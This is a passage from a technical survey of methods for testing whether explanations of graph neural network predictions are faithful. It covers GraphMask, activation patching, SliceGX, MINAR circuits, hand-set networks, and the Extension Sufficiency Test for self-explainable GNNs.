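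ReLU breaks this equality, because its derivative can be zero even when a larger change would affect the output. He, Mishne and their co-authors extend part of the result to ReLU networks by assuming, much as in the random-walk estimate of influence, that every unit is active independently with the same probability. They also tested the scores on ReLU networks. One predicted the number of steps from a node to the nearest infected node, in random graphs of 1,000 nodes with 50 infected. In all four of its layers, the gradient scores were very similar to the results of cutting the edges.

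Scores for separate layers can also reveal a path. In the same experiment, He, Mishne and their co-authors searched the layered graph for the route with the highest score. That route matched the true infection path for 99% of the nodes they examined, compared with 91% for an earlier approximate search. However, they left out nodes with more than one shortest infection path. Scoring edges one at a time is least reliable for these nodes, because cutting one path changes little if another is enough.

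### Masks that differ between layers

GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced, looks for whole sets of messages that the network can do without. For every edge $(u,v)$ in every layer $k$, it chooses a value $z$ of 0 or 1 and changes the message $m$ to

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

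Here $b^{(k)}$ is a learned vector shared by all edges in the layer. It replaces each discarded message, because a network trained on well-connected nodes may behave erratically when most of a node's messages disappear. The original network's weights stay fixed.

The simplest approach would be to find the smallest adequate set of messages for each graph separately. Schlichtkrull and colleagues show that this produces a problem they call hindsight bias. They trained a one-layer network on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges to determine, given two colours, whether a graph had more edges of the first colour than of the second. The network was always right, so it must have used every edge of both colours. But when the answer is "yes", a single edge of the first colour is enough to reproduce it.

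GraphMask avoids this by training one small classifier on many graphs to choose all the values of $z$. The classifier receives only the message and the embeddings of the nodes that send and receive it, not the final prediction. In the table, precision is the share of marked edges that are important, and recall is the share of important edges that each method marks.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
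|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest adequate set | 100% | 17% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 17% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 97% | 26% |
| GraphMask, one classifier for all graphs | 99% | 100% |

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions by combining information from several documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. About half of the messages it kept were in the first layer. Edges between mentions with no other relation made up 74% of all edges. GraphMask kept some of them in the first layer and none in the later two. Deleting these edges from the input could not have revealed that difference.

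When they fitted the masks to each question separately, only 0.4% of the messages they kept were in the first layer and 91% were in the last. To check which pattern was right, they removed all the messages in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell by 26% without the first layer's messages and by 7% without the last layer's. Removing all of a layer's messages is a crude intervention, but the result clearly favours the shared classifier.

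The GraphMask paper also examined a network for labelling the roles of words in a sentence, which multiplies each message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Messages with low gates were not always unimportant. Dropping the 42% of messages with the lowest gates lowered the network's score by 16%, while GraphMask replaced 84–96% of the messages in two versions of the network and lowered the score by less than 1%. Some of the difference may come from GraphMask's replacement vector, since the gate test dropped messages without replacing them.

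GraphMask's classifier uses embeddings from the intact run, which still contain information from messages that the mask removes in earlier layers. The choice of which later messages to replace could in principle leak some of that information, much as the green and violet nodes encoded the label in the earlier example.

A mask also doesn't show how the network uses a message. It may show that an edge matters in layer 1, but not which components of the embeddings carry its effect to the output.

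### From the subgraph to the components to the output

The claim that layer $\ell$ uses a subgraph combines two causal claims: that the subgraph affects certain components of the embeddings at layer $\ell$, and that those components affect the output.

To test how the subgraph affects the components, we can alter it in layers 1 to $\ell$ and compare the components before and after. For an activation rule, we would check whether the nodes still activate it. This doesn't require the prediction.

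To test the effect on the output, we change the components themselves, usually by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes copying anything from a single neuron to a whole layer. In a GNN, we copy values node by node, so both runs need the same nodes. We can meet this requirement by replacing the subgraph with one of the same shape or by cutting edges without removing atoms.

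With invented probabilities, the four runs might look like this:

| Run | Input to layers 1 to $\ell$ | Chosen components at layer $\ell$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | As computed | 0.90 |
| Altered | Subgraph replaced | As computed | 0.30 |
| Restored | Subgraph replaced | Copied from the intact run | 0.85 |
| Reversed | Original | Copied from the altered run | 0.35 |

All four runs use the original edges after layer $\ell$. Replacing the subgraph lowers the probability by 0.60. Restoring the chosen components raises it by 0.55, which *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) would call the components' effect. As a share of the original drop, this is

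$$\frac{0.85 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.92$$

The reversed run gives the same share, since 0.90 − 0.35 is also 0.55. Most of the subgraph's effect on this prediction therefore passes through the chosen components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the share can be above 1 if the patch overshoots, or below 0 if it pushes the output the wrong way.

The restored and reversed runs test both causal claims at once. If replacing the subgraph had left the components unchanged, copying them would have no effect, and the last two rows would be 0.30 and 0.90. The same values would appear if the components had changed without affecting the output. Comparing the components directly distinguishes these two cases.

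The two runs can also support different conclusions. If the restored run gives 0.85 but the reversed run gives 0.88, the chosen components are enough to carry the effect, but something else in the layer carries it too. This is likely when a network has several components that detect the same thing. Xuanyuan and colleagues found at least three components in one network that respond to nitro groups. Changing one might do nothing while the others remain active, so we should patch them separately and then together. If both runs give 0.35, the components are needed but work only with others.

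In the ether, patching can separate the effects of components that change together. Cutting C–D in layer 1 changes C's embedding from (2, 1) to (3, 0) and D's from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the second number of the readout falls from 9 to 5. Restoring C's second number brings the readout's second number back to 9, while restoring both atoms' first numbers leaves it at 5. Cutting the bond therefore changes three numbers in the embeddings, but only the change in C's second number affects the prediction. A rule based on the first numbers could describe the layer's activity correctly and still be irrelevant to the prediction.

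### What to restore, and what to compare it with

If we restore every component at every node in the altered run, the later layers of a network without skip connections receive the same embeddings and edges as in the intact run, so the probability returns to exactly 0.90. This would happen with any subgraph at any layer, so it is not evidence of what the layer captures. Similarly, copying every altered embedding into the intact run gives exactly 0.30. Both runs are still useful for checking the code.

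Skip connections change this. If the readout combines the embeddings of layers 1 and 2, and we restore only layer 2, the altered layer 1 still affects the output. We might then get 0.70 instead of 0.90, and the 0.20 difference would be the part of the effect that bypasses layer 2.

Restoring nearly every component is almost as uninformative. If we choose 18 of 20 components at every node, a high score is likely whichever 18 we pick. We should repeat the restored run with the same number of randomly chosen components at the same nodes. If random choices bring the probability back to 0.80 on average, our 0.85 is unremarkable, because the layer spreads the information widely. If they bring it back only to 0.40, we have good evidence that the components we chose matter.

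*From Approximation to Emergence* lists copying several correlated variables at once among the main risks of patching. If replacing a nitro group also changes a component that tracks how many oxygens a molecule has, patching that component may show an effect that has nothing to do with nitro groups. A replacement with the same number of oxygens, such as a carboxyl group, avoids this particular problem.

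Patching can also create an unfamiliar embedding by mixing values from two runs, even if every embedding in both runs was ordinary. The distance check from the previous section works here too, as long as we apply it to the embeddings after patching.

### Reading a layer with the final classifier

*SliceGX* feeds the embeddings from layer $\ell$ straight into the network's final classifier, which gives a shortened network that makes an early prediction. Yu and colleagues call a connected subgraph factual if keeping only the subgraph preserves both the early and the final label, and counterfactual if deleting its edges changes both. Both definitions require the two labels to agree on the full graph.

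To find such a subgraph, the method repeatedly picks pairs of nodes that influence many others at layer $\ell$ and have varied embeddings, adds any nodes needed to connect them, and checks the result. If the check fails, it swaps nodes. If no subgraph passes, it returns the entire ego-graph of radius $\ell$.

The experiments used three-layer GCNs on six datasets. On Cora, deleting SliceGX's explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.71, and keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.05. The figures for SubgraphX were 0.47 and 0.10. SliceGX had the best results on all six datasets and was 6 to 55 times faster than competing methods.

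These results are weaker evidence about layers than they seem. The main comparison is at layer 3 of a three-layer network, where the shortened network and the full one are identical. Yu and colleagues also compared SliceGX with GraphMask and another method at layers 1 and 2, and SliceGX did better there too. But they measured fidelity on the shortened network, so the scores measure how well a subgraph explains the early prediction, not its effect through the remaining layers. The explanations could also be large, with up to 5% of the graph's nodes, not counting connecting nodes. On Cora, that is 135 papers for a single prediction.

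The more basic problem is that the classifier was trained on embeddings from the last layer, and nothing in training requires an embedding component to mean the same thing at layer 1 as at layer 3. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the classifier creates a "new" model, so they require the early and final labels to agree. They decided against retraining the classifier for each layer because this could introduce further differences from the original network.

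The classifier can predict the same label after two different layers for different reasons. Suppose we want to classify atom C in the ether. Layer 1 works as before, but layer 2 now turns the sum (s, t) into (t, 0), and the classifier outputs "active" if the first number is above zero. That number depends mostly on how many carbons are nearby after layer 1, and on the oxygen after layer 2. On the full molecule, C's embedding is (2, 1) after layer 1 and (2, 0) after layer 2, so both predictions are "active".

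| Bonds kept | Early prediction | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | Active | Active |
| Only C–D | Inactive | Active |
| All except C–D | Active | Inactive |
| A–C and C–D | Active | Active |

The final prediction depends on C–D, and cutting that bond only in layer 1 still halves the number the classifier uses, from 2 to 1. Yet C–D alone fails both conditions for an explanation at layer 1. C–D and A–C together meet the factual condition, although A–C has no effect on the final prediction. Unlike the full network, the shortened network responds to the carbons.

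Work on language models also distinguishes between what we can read from a layer and what the network uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its intermediate layers, as an observational tool that finds correlations, and recommends patching for causal claims. SliceGX is close to a logit lens for GNNs, with added checks on the input. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studied a language model that learns a graph from examples in its prompt, and used patching to show that late layers control its predictions about neighbouring nodes. The effect extended to edges absent from the patched run's prompt, so copying transitions from that prompt can't fully explain it.

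Xuanyuan and colleagues give examples of GNN components that match a recognisable concept very well but have little weight in the final prediction. In the network that sorts films, some components that detect well-connected actors have positive weights for both action and romance. If a component's two weights are equal, it raises both scores by the same amount and does not affect the choice between the genres.

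The early prediction is still useful for deciding where to look for a mistake. In one case study, Yu and colleagues examined a fraudulent review that the network labelled correctly at layers 1 and 2 but as benign at layer 3. They traced the mistake to a benign review three steps away, and suggested fine-tuning layer 3 or using a two-layer network. The early and final labels disagree, so no subgraph at layers 1 or 2 can satisfy their definition for the final label, and the subgraphs shown for those layers can only explain the early predictions. To confirm the diagnosis, we would remove the distant review's influence in the full network and see whether the label changes back to fraudulent.

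### Circuits of neurons in a GNN

Few published experiments intervene on the hidden activations of GNNs. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest suppressing components but leave it to future work, and the fidelity tests of INSIDE-GNN change only the input graph. The most developed work on a network's internals is *MINAR* (2026), which He, Jenne and colleagues describe as the first attempt, to their knowledge, at automated circuit discovery in GNNs. A circuit here is a small set of connections between neurons that is responsible for some behaviour. These connections are part of the network's learned functions, not the input graph.

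Testing each connection separately would take one run per connection. MINAR instead uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. It compares an intact input with a corrupted one that has the same nodes and edges but different features. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the basic score is

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

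Here $z_i^{\,v}$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are neuron $i$'s values at node $v$ in the intact and corrupted runs. The derivative measures how strongly the value $\psi_j$ of neuron $j$ affects $\mathcal{L}_v$, the difference between the two outputs at that node. MINAR averages the scores over many graphs and takes the absolute value. It then builds the circuit from complete paths from input to output that contain the highest-scoring connections.

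He and colleagues first tried this on a two-layer network trained to calculate shortest distances from a source node. The standard method, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates each node's distance by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them and keeping the smallest sum. Earlier work had predicted that ten connections would be enough, and MINAR found a circuit of ten among the network's 18,240. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's loss rose to about 21,871.

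That last figure shows that the rest of the network can't do the task, but its size means little because the loss divides by the network's output, so outputs near zero make the loss enormous. The result also depends more on the network than on attribution patching. Ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same ten, because training had penalised unnecessary weights until few others mattered. After 1,000 rounds of training, the full network already performed well, but the circuit extracted from it had 73 connections.

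A circuit can show how a layer computes something. In a version of the experiment without self-loops, the network had to compare a node's own distance $a$ with the best offer from its neighbours, $b$. MINAR's circuit of 17 connections did this using

$$\min(a, b) = b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$$

One neuron holds a value proportional to ReLU(b − a), where a is the node's own distance and b is the best offer. The next layer subtracts this value from b. If a is 5 and b is 7, the result is 7 − 2 = 5.

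Circuits can also expose shortcuts. He and colleagues trained a similar network to calculate distances and, at the same time, to determine which nodes a breadth-first search could reach from the source. It had a separate input for each task. The circuit for both tasks had 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for distances alone. The reachability output was

$$-0.2927 \times (\text{internal distance value}) + 2.6463$$

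The network had learned to classify a node as reachable if its distance was small enough. It scored 100% on the reachability test, so test accuracy couldn't have revealed this. According to the formula, the output becomes negative when the internal distance value exceeds about 9.0. We can check this by making the edges longer, which should eventually cause the network to classify a reachable node as unreachable.

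The circuit alone was right about reachability 98% of the time. The network without the circuit was right 82% of the time, the same score as calling every node reachable.

He and colleagues also studied a larger network trained on seven graph algorithms at once. Circuits with less than 1% of its 99,712 connections overlapped strongly for related tasks, such as three algorithms that depend on edge lengths. On this network, gradient-based scores usually gave better circuits than weight size did. The simplest of these scores, the gradient with respect to each weight, often did better than attribution patching.

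MINAR's scores are averages over nodes, which limits what they can show about a subgraph. A connection that raises the output difference at half of the nodes and lowers it by the same amount at the other half would score zero. Even when effects don't cancel, the score doesn't show where in the graph the connection matters.

MINAR also corrupts features while leaving the edges alone, so it doesn't test how an embedding responds to a change in structure. That makes it a poor fit for tasks that depend only on structure, such as finding nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph. For that task, He and colleagues corrupted only the numbers that mark each node's position in a list. They suggest altering the graph itself as an extension.

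For a mined subgraph, we could make the corrupted graph by reconnecting a few edges while keeping the same nodes and their degrees. After confirming that the network can distinguish the two graphs, we could patch the components in the activation rule at the nodes that activate the rule. Neither MINAR nor the tests of INSIDE-GNN follow a structure from the input, through particular components at one layer, to the output.

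## Trying the tests on models whose reasoning is known

Scores from deletion, replacement and patching are hard to judge when nobody knows what the network uses. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about". Many benchmarks therefore use artificial graphs with a planted motif and treat that motif as the correct explanation. A better check is to run the tests on networks whose reasoning we know, at least in part.

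### Why a planted motif is not the correct answer

In a planted-motif benchmark, the designer adds a structure such as a house to some graphs and makes the label depend on it. An explanation method scores well if it marks the house. But the designer controls only the labels, and a network can predict them without using the house. In BA2, a network could classify most graphs from their total number of edges. An explanation that marked the house would then score well even though it misdescribed how the network classifies graphs.

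A network may also use only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle inside it. If a network responds only to the roof, an explanation that marks only the roof is correct, yet the benchmark penalises it for omitting the walls and floor. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that gives the right prediction on a specific trained network. This takes the network into account, but it risks the hindsight bias that GraphMask's developers found in star-shaped graphs, where one edge could reproduce an answer that the network had reached by counting many edges.

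Faber and colleagues made an early case against these comparisons in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), they tested five explanation methods, including GNNExplainer. Their code builds three tasks of its own, called infection, community and saturation. Later researchers cite their work as a warning about default predictions, where a network learns to recognise one class and assigns everything else to the other. The network then doesn't use the motif planted for the second class. The BA2 results fit this pattern, since the network seemed to classify almost any damaged graph as a cycle.

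Some researchers have used planted motifs to validate the faithfulness measures. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explanation methods on three datasets, both by its measures of necessity and sufficiency and by agreement with known motifs. The rankings were highly correlated, and the paper concludes that we can trust the measures where no motif is known. But if a network relied on a shortcut, a measure that correctly exposed the shortcut would disagree with the motif and appear unreliable.

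A planted structure is good evidence about a network only if we also know how the network responds when the structure changes. In the infection task from the previous section, the network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node. If there is only one shortest path, cutting an edge on it changes the correct answer. A network that is right both before and after the cut must be using that edge, directly or through its effect on other messages. Accuracy on the original graphs alone doesn't show that the network uses the edge.

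### A network with weights set by hand

We can avoid the problem entirely by choosing the weights ourselves. The following one-layer network gives each atom $v$ a score:

$$s_v = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 n_v + o_v - 4)$$

Here $n_v$ is 1 if the atom is a nitrogen and 0 otherwise, and $o_v$ is the number of oxygens bonded to it. A nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and a nitrogen with only one scores 0. A carbon scores 0 even with four oxygen neighbours. The readout adds the scores, and the network outputs "active" if the total is above zero.

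Nitrobenzene has a total of 1, all of it from the nitrogen. Because we know where the total comes from, we can check how the keep and delete tests rate different explanations. Deleting an atom also removes its bonds.

| Marked part of nitrobenzene | Total if we keep only this part | Total if we delete it | Is the explanation right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and both oxygens | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The same atoms and the neighbouring carbon | 1 | 0 | No, it has one atom too many |
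| Nitrogen and one oxygen | 0 | 0 | No, it leaves out an oxygen |
| Carbon ring | 0 | 1 | No |
| Whole molecule | 1 | 0 | No, it has six atoms too many |

The tests reject the ring and the incomplete nitro group, but the correct explanation and the two oversized ones get identical results. Deleting one atom at a time distinguishes the correct explanation from the oversized ones. Deleting the neighbouring carbon leaves the total at 1, while deleting the nitrogen or either oxygen lowers it to 0.

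That carbon is still part of the layer's input. If we changed it to an oxygen, the nitrogen would have three oxygen neighbours and the total would rise to 2. So the carbon can affect the score, but the prediction would still be "active" without it.

Scoring explanations of the same network against a planted motif can give the wrong result. Suppose a designer labels a molecule "active" if it contains a nitro group attached to a benzene ring, and no molecule in the dataset has a nitro group anywhere else. Our network is then 100% accurate. The benchmark's correct answer has nine atoms, but the network uses only three of them. An explanation with those three atoms has a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 0.5, while an explanation with all nine scores 1.

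We can also add a structure that the layer detects but the network ignores. We add a second component, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_v - 1)$, where $c_v$ is the number of carbons bonded to the atom, and the classifier gives it a weight of zero. Suppose that all the nitro compounds in a collection contain a benzene ring and that every other molecule has at most one carbon. The second component is then positive for at least one atom in every "active" molecule and for no atom in any "inactive" one. INSIDE-GNN could find a perfect activation rule here and describe it with a chain of three carbons. The chain would correctly describe what activates the component, but it would be a false explanation of the prediction. A test of what the model uses should reject that explanation. Patching would do so, because changing the second component never changes the output.

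"Inactive" predictions are harder to explain. In a molecule without a nitro group, any single atom is a smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction "inactive". Deleting that atom can't make the molecule "active", so the atom is unnecessary and its combined faithfulness score is zero. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that such tasks exist. Such tasks are a problem for any method that looks for the smallest subgraph with the same prediction.

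A test that fails on this network is unlikely to work on a trained one, but passing is weak evidence that it will. This network has one layer, no redundancy and whole-number weights, whereas a trained network may spread the same information over many components.

### Networks that select their own explanation

Self-explainable GNNs seem to offer trained networks with known reasoning. With $e$ for the extractor, $g$ for the classifier and $R = e(G)$ for the subgraph that passes between them, the prediction is

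$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

If the classifier receives only $R$, the prediction ought to depend on $R$. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) checked several of these networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) summarise that work as finding that the classifiers seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

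One cause is that information from the rest of the graph leaks into the selected part. The extractor is a GNN, so when it selects a node, the node's embedding already contains information about its surroundings. Some designs pass these embeddings to the classifier instead of the original features.

In the ether from the earlier sections, the three ring carbons have second numbers of 1, 1 and 2 after two layers, all due to the oxygen. Suppose the extractor selects only the ring and passes these embeddings to a classifier that outputs "active" when the second numbers add up to more than zero. The sum is 4, so the classifier outputs "active", but the explanation leaves out the oxygen that the prediction depends on. If the classifier instead applied the same layers to the ring's original features, the sum would be 0 and the output "inactive".

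Azzolin and colleagues examined this leak and three others: low but nonzero scores for irrelevant edges, readouts that include nodes outside the explanation, and non-local aggregation, for instance through virtual nodes. They closed the leaks, separately and together, in six combinations of network and purpose. The table shows some of the larger effects, with faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. CMNIST contains coloured images of digits, converted to graphs. The figures for CIGA and LECI are for test graphs unlike the training ones.

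| Network and dataset | Change | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGA, Motif2 | Original features for the classifier | 38 → 49 | 46% → 53% |
| CIGA, CMNIST | Original features for the classifier | 36 → 49 | 23% → 13% |
| CIGA, Motif2 | Readout weighted towards the explanation | 38 → 54 | 46% → 45% |
| LECI, CMNIST | Only local aggregation | 48 → 57 | 26% → 46% |
| GSAT, Motif-Size | Scores of exactly 0 or 1 | 60 → 22 | 90% → 54% |
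| LECI, CMNIST | All of the last three changes | 48 → 61 | 26% → 75% |

The change to the readout was the most reliable. It improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it the same in four, though several of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. That count excludes two datasets, one of molecules and one of short texts, where the change lowered faithfulness in four of six cases. Azzolin and colleagues argue that a network may gain nothing from concentrating on a small subgraph in those two datasets. An ordinary GNN did about as well on them, and the explanations tended to score all parts of the graph nearly equally.

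Closing these leaks can't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the extractor still has access to the whole graph. A change outside the explanation can make the extractor select a different subgraph, which can then change the classifier's output. The selection can therefore carry information that the selected nodes don't contain.

### How the choice of a node can encode the label

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen in a network with perfect accuracy. They define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. The extractor selects the node that stands for the label, as with the green and violet nodes in the first section, where the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones.

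According to the theorem, this arrangement achieves the best possible value of the training objective for five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). The theorem holds if the graph determines the label, the extractor makes clear-cut choices, and the explanation can't be empty.

SMGNN shows why the objective doesn't prevent it. Apart from a term that is zero when all scores are 0 or 1, SMGNN minimises

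$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\lambda}{|V|} \sum_{u \in V} p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the relevance score of node $u$, $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large explanations. Suppose a coloured graph has 30 blue nodes, 20 red ones, one green and one violet, so 52 in total, and $\lambda$ is 0.4, as in the paper's experiments on this data. Each explanation below can go with a perfect prediction, so the classification loss is zero and only the penalty differs.

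| Explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The violet node | 0.4 × 1/52 = 0.008 |
| All 30 blue nodes | 0.4 × 30/52 = 0.231 |
| All 50 red and blue nodes | 0.4 × 50/52 = 0.385 |

The least informative explanation has the lowest penalty. Training doesn't always find it, but nothing in the objective favours a more informative one.

The green and violet nodes can also swap roles without affecting any prediction. Two equally accurate networks may therefore give the same explanation for opposite classes. Both assignments appear in the paper, where violet stands for "more blue nodes" in the worked example and green does in the experiments.

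Real datasets rarely contain such nodes, but a second theorem allows the codes to be whole subgraphs and doesn't require each code to appear in every graph. If the codes are no larger than the structure that really determines the label, the same five designs can do at least as well by selecting the codes.

Two small graphs illustrate the tests. The first has three red nodes and two blue nodes, and its explanation is the green node. The second has two red and three blue, and its explanation is the violet node. When neither red nor blue has a majority, the network selects the green node.

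| Change | Green explanation | Violet explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the marked node | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
| Delete the marked node | Classifier becomes uncertain | Classifier becomes uncertain |
| Delete edges elsewhere | Prediction stays the same | Prediction stays the same |
| Delete two nodes of the majority colour | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |

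The green node passes both the keep test and the delete test. Keeping it leaves no red or blue nodes, so the counts are tied at zero and the network selects green as before. Deleting it disrupts the prediction because the classifier depends on its code, so a necessity test can't show that an explanation like this is false. Only the last change in the table reveals both false explanations, because it alters the counts that the extractor uses.

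### How often the tests reject false explanations

Someone who controls a network's training can make it give false explanations. Azzolin and colleagues did this with three designs on four datasets, and accuracy mostly stayed close to normal. On MUTAG, GSAT was 80.6% accurate with ordinary training and 79.6% accurate when trained to give false explanations. Those explanations marked hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other.

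In the first section's experiment with plausible but false explanations, the networks classified images of digits in which the colour of two corner patches indicated the digit. The explanations matched the digit and its immediate surroundings with F1 scores of 99%, so they would have scored nearly perfectly on a planted-motif benchmark. But when the patches had the colour of a different digit, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT.

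These networks make it possible to test the tests. Earlier studies compared faithfulness measures with planted motifs or checked whether scores fell as explanations became more random. Azzolin and colleagues instead counted how many known-false explanations each measure rejected. For a measure of sufficiency, the rejection ratio over a set $D$ of graphs and explanations is

$$\mathrm{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(G,R) \in D} \max_{G'} \mathbb{1}\{f(G) \neq f(G')\}$$

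The altered graphs $G'$ are those the measure allows, up to 50 for each explanation. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise, so a single changed prediction is enough to reject an explanation. A near-even split of probabilities, between 0.4 and 0.6 for two classes, also counts as a change. For necessity, the measure instead rejects an explanation if any alteration leaves the prediction the same.

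The table shows the percentage of false explanations rejected, so higher is better. The texts are short messages labelled by sentiment, and their false explanations mark a comma or a full stop.

| Measure | GSAT, MUTAG | SMGNN, coloured nodes | SMGNN, texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (fidelity-minus) | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Delete the explanation (fidelity-plus) | 5% | 20% | 44% |
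| Swap the rest with another graph's | 99% | 0% | 14% |
| Delete random edges from the rest | 70% | 0% | 4% |
| EST, the paper's new measure | 94% | 48% | 54% |

The two simplest tests missed most of the false explanations. The keep test's 21% success rate for GSAT varied widely across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Deleting random edges had no effect on the coloured graphs because their labels depend on the number of nodes.

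A test could score 100% on this benchmark by rejecting every explanation. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also trained networks whose explanations a good test should accept. These explanations contain enough information to determine the label, such as all the blue nodes in a graph with a blue majority.

| Measure | False, SMGNN, coloured nodes | Sufficient, SMGNN, coloured nodes | False, GSAT, digits | Sufficient, GSAT, digits |
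|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12% | 1% | 65% | 1% |
| Swap the rest | 0% | 76% | 99% | 35% |
| Delete random edges from the rest | 0% | 0% | 99% | 15% |
| EST | 48% | 1% | 100% | 5% |

On the coloured graphs, swapping accepted every false explanation and rejected most of the sufficient ones. This follows from the definition of the swap, which takes the replacement from another graph with the same label. If the explanation is a violet node, the new graph gets all the red and blue nodes of another graph with a blue majority, so the prediction stays the same. If the explanation is 30 blue nodes, the new graph gets only the other graph's red nodes. If that other graph had 45 blue nodes and 40 red ones, the new graph has 30 blue and 40 red, and the prediction changes.

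This isn't strictly an error, because 30 blue nodes don't guarantee a blue majority if the test may add red ones. But it makes the 99% on MUTAG hard to interpret. Across both datasets and all three designs, swapping rejected between 35% and 93% of the sufficient explanations. MUTAG had no such check because nobody knows exactly which atoms would be sufficient there, so we also don't know how many good explanations EST would reject on it.

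### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST stands for Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation and tries different combinations of the remaining nodes and edges:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Every $G'$ contains the whole explanation $R$ and adds nothing that wasn't in the original graph. There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the algorithm samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability 1/2, then does the same with each remaining edge outside it. After a fixed number of samples, it reports the largest change in prediction instead of the average, so that many harmless deletions can't hide one that matters.

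On the coloured graphs, EST rejected only 48–49% of the false explanations. Azzolin and colleagues point to the limit of 50 samples as a reason. With more samples, its rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the rates for the other measures stayed at about 17% or below.

EST's sampling also makes large majorities hard to reverse. Suppose a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the network counts them correctly. Keeping each node with probability 1/2 leaves about 30 blue and 20 red. The chance that blue loses its majority is 2.8% in each sample, and 76% in at least one of 50 samples. With 70 blue and 30 red, those chances fall to 0.004% and 0.2%. Even with 1,000 samples, the chance of reversing the prediction at least once is less than 4%.

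A more targeted search would help here. Deleting only blue nodes would reverse either majority in a single attempt. On other data, we could sample at random and also delete all nodes of one type at a time, such as all the oxygens in a molecule. It also makes sense to include the explanation on its own, which EST's definition allows but random sampling almost never produces in a large graph.

If EST could try every allowed graph, it would accept an explanation only if no deletion from the rest of the graph can change the prediction. That guarantee is useful, but an explanation can meet it without describing the whole computation. In the graph with three red and two blue nodes, the network counts all five, but any two red nodes would pass because the two blue nodes can at most tie with them.

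EST also can't detect irrelevant additions. With the hand-set network, it would accept nitrobenzene's nitro group alone, the nitro group with a carbon, and the whole molecule. We would need a necessity test, such as deleting a fixed number of edges, to tell them apart.

Like other deletion tests, EST can produce graphs unlike the training data and reject a good explanation because of them. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they think letting a false explanation pass is worse. An auditor may agree, but someone who wants to know what a network uses should treat a rejection as a reason for further tests. The controls for off-distribution graphs apply here too.

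### False explanations without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same three designs with their usual objectives, choosing settings that encourage small explanations. The accuracies and rejection ratios below are averages over several training runs, but the descriptions mostly come from examples in a single run.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | What the explanations mark | Rejected by EST | Rejected by the keep test |
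|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, coloured nodes | 100% | One red or one blue node | 59% | 12% |
| DIR, coloured nodes | 98% | The violet node or one blue node | 70% | 28% |
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 99% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing | 87% | 54% |
| GSAT, digits | 95% | The digit and some background | 2% | 1% |
| SMGNN, digits | 87% | Background | 99.5% | 69% |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 81% | Individual atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen | 65% | 51% |
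| GSAT, texts | 84% | The whole text | 0% | 0% |
| DIR, texts | 83% | Commas, full stops and common words | 50% | 38% |
| SMGNN, texts | 83% | Emotional words | 4% | 2% |

Misleading explanations can therefore appear without anyone intending them. They aren't inevitable, since GSAT marked the digits and SMGNN marked emotional words. But the same design can do well on one dataset and badly on another, so SMGNN's good result on texts is no reason to trust its explanations of images.

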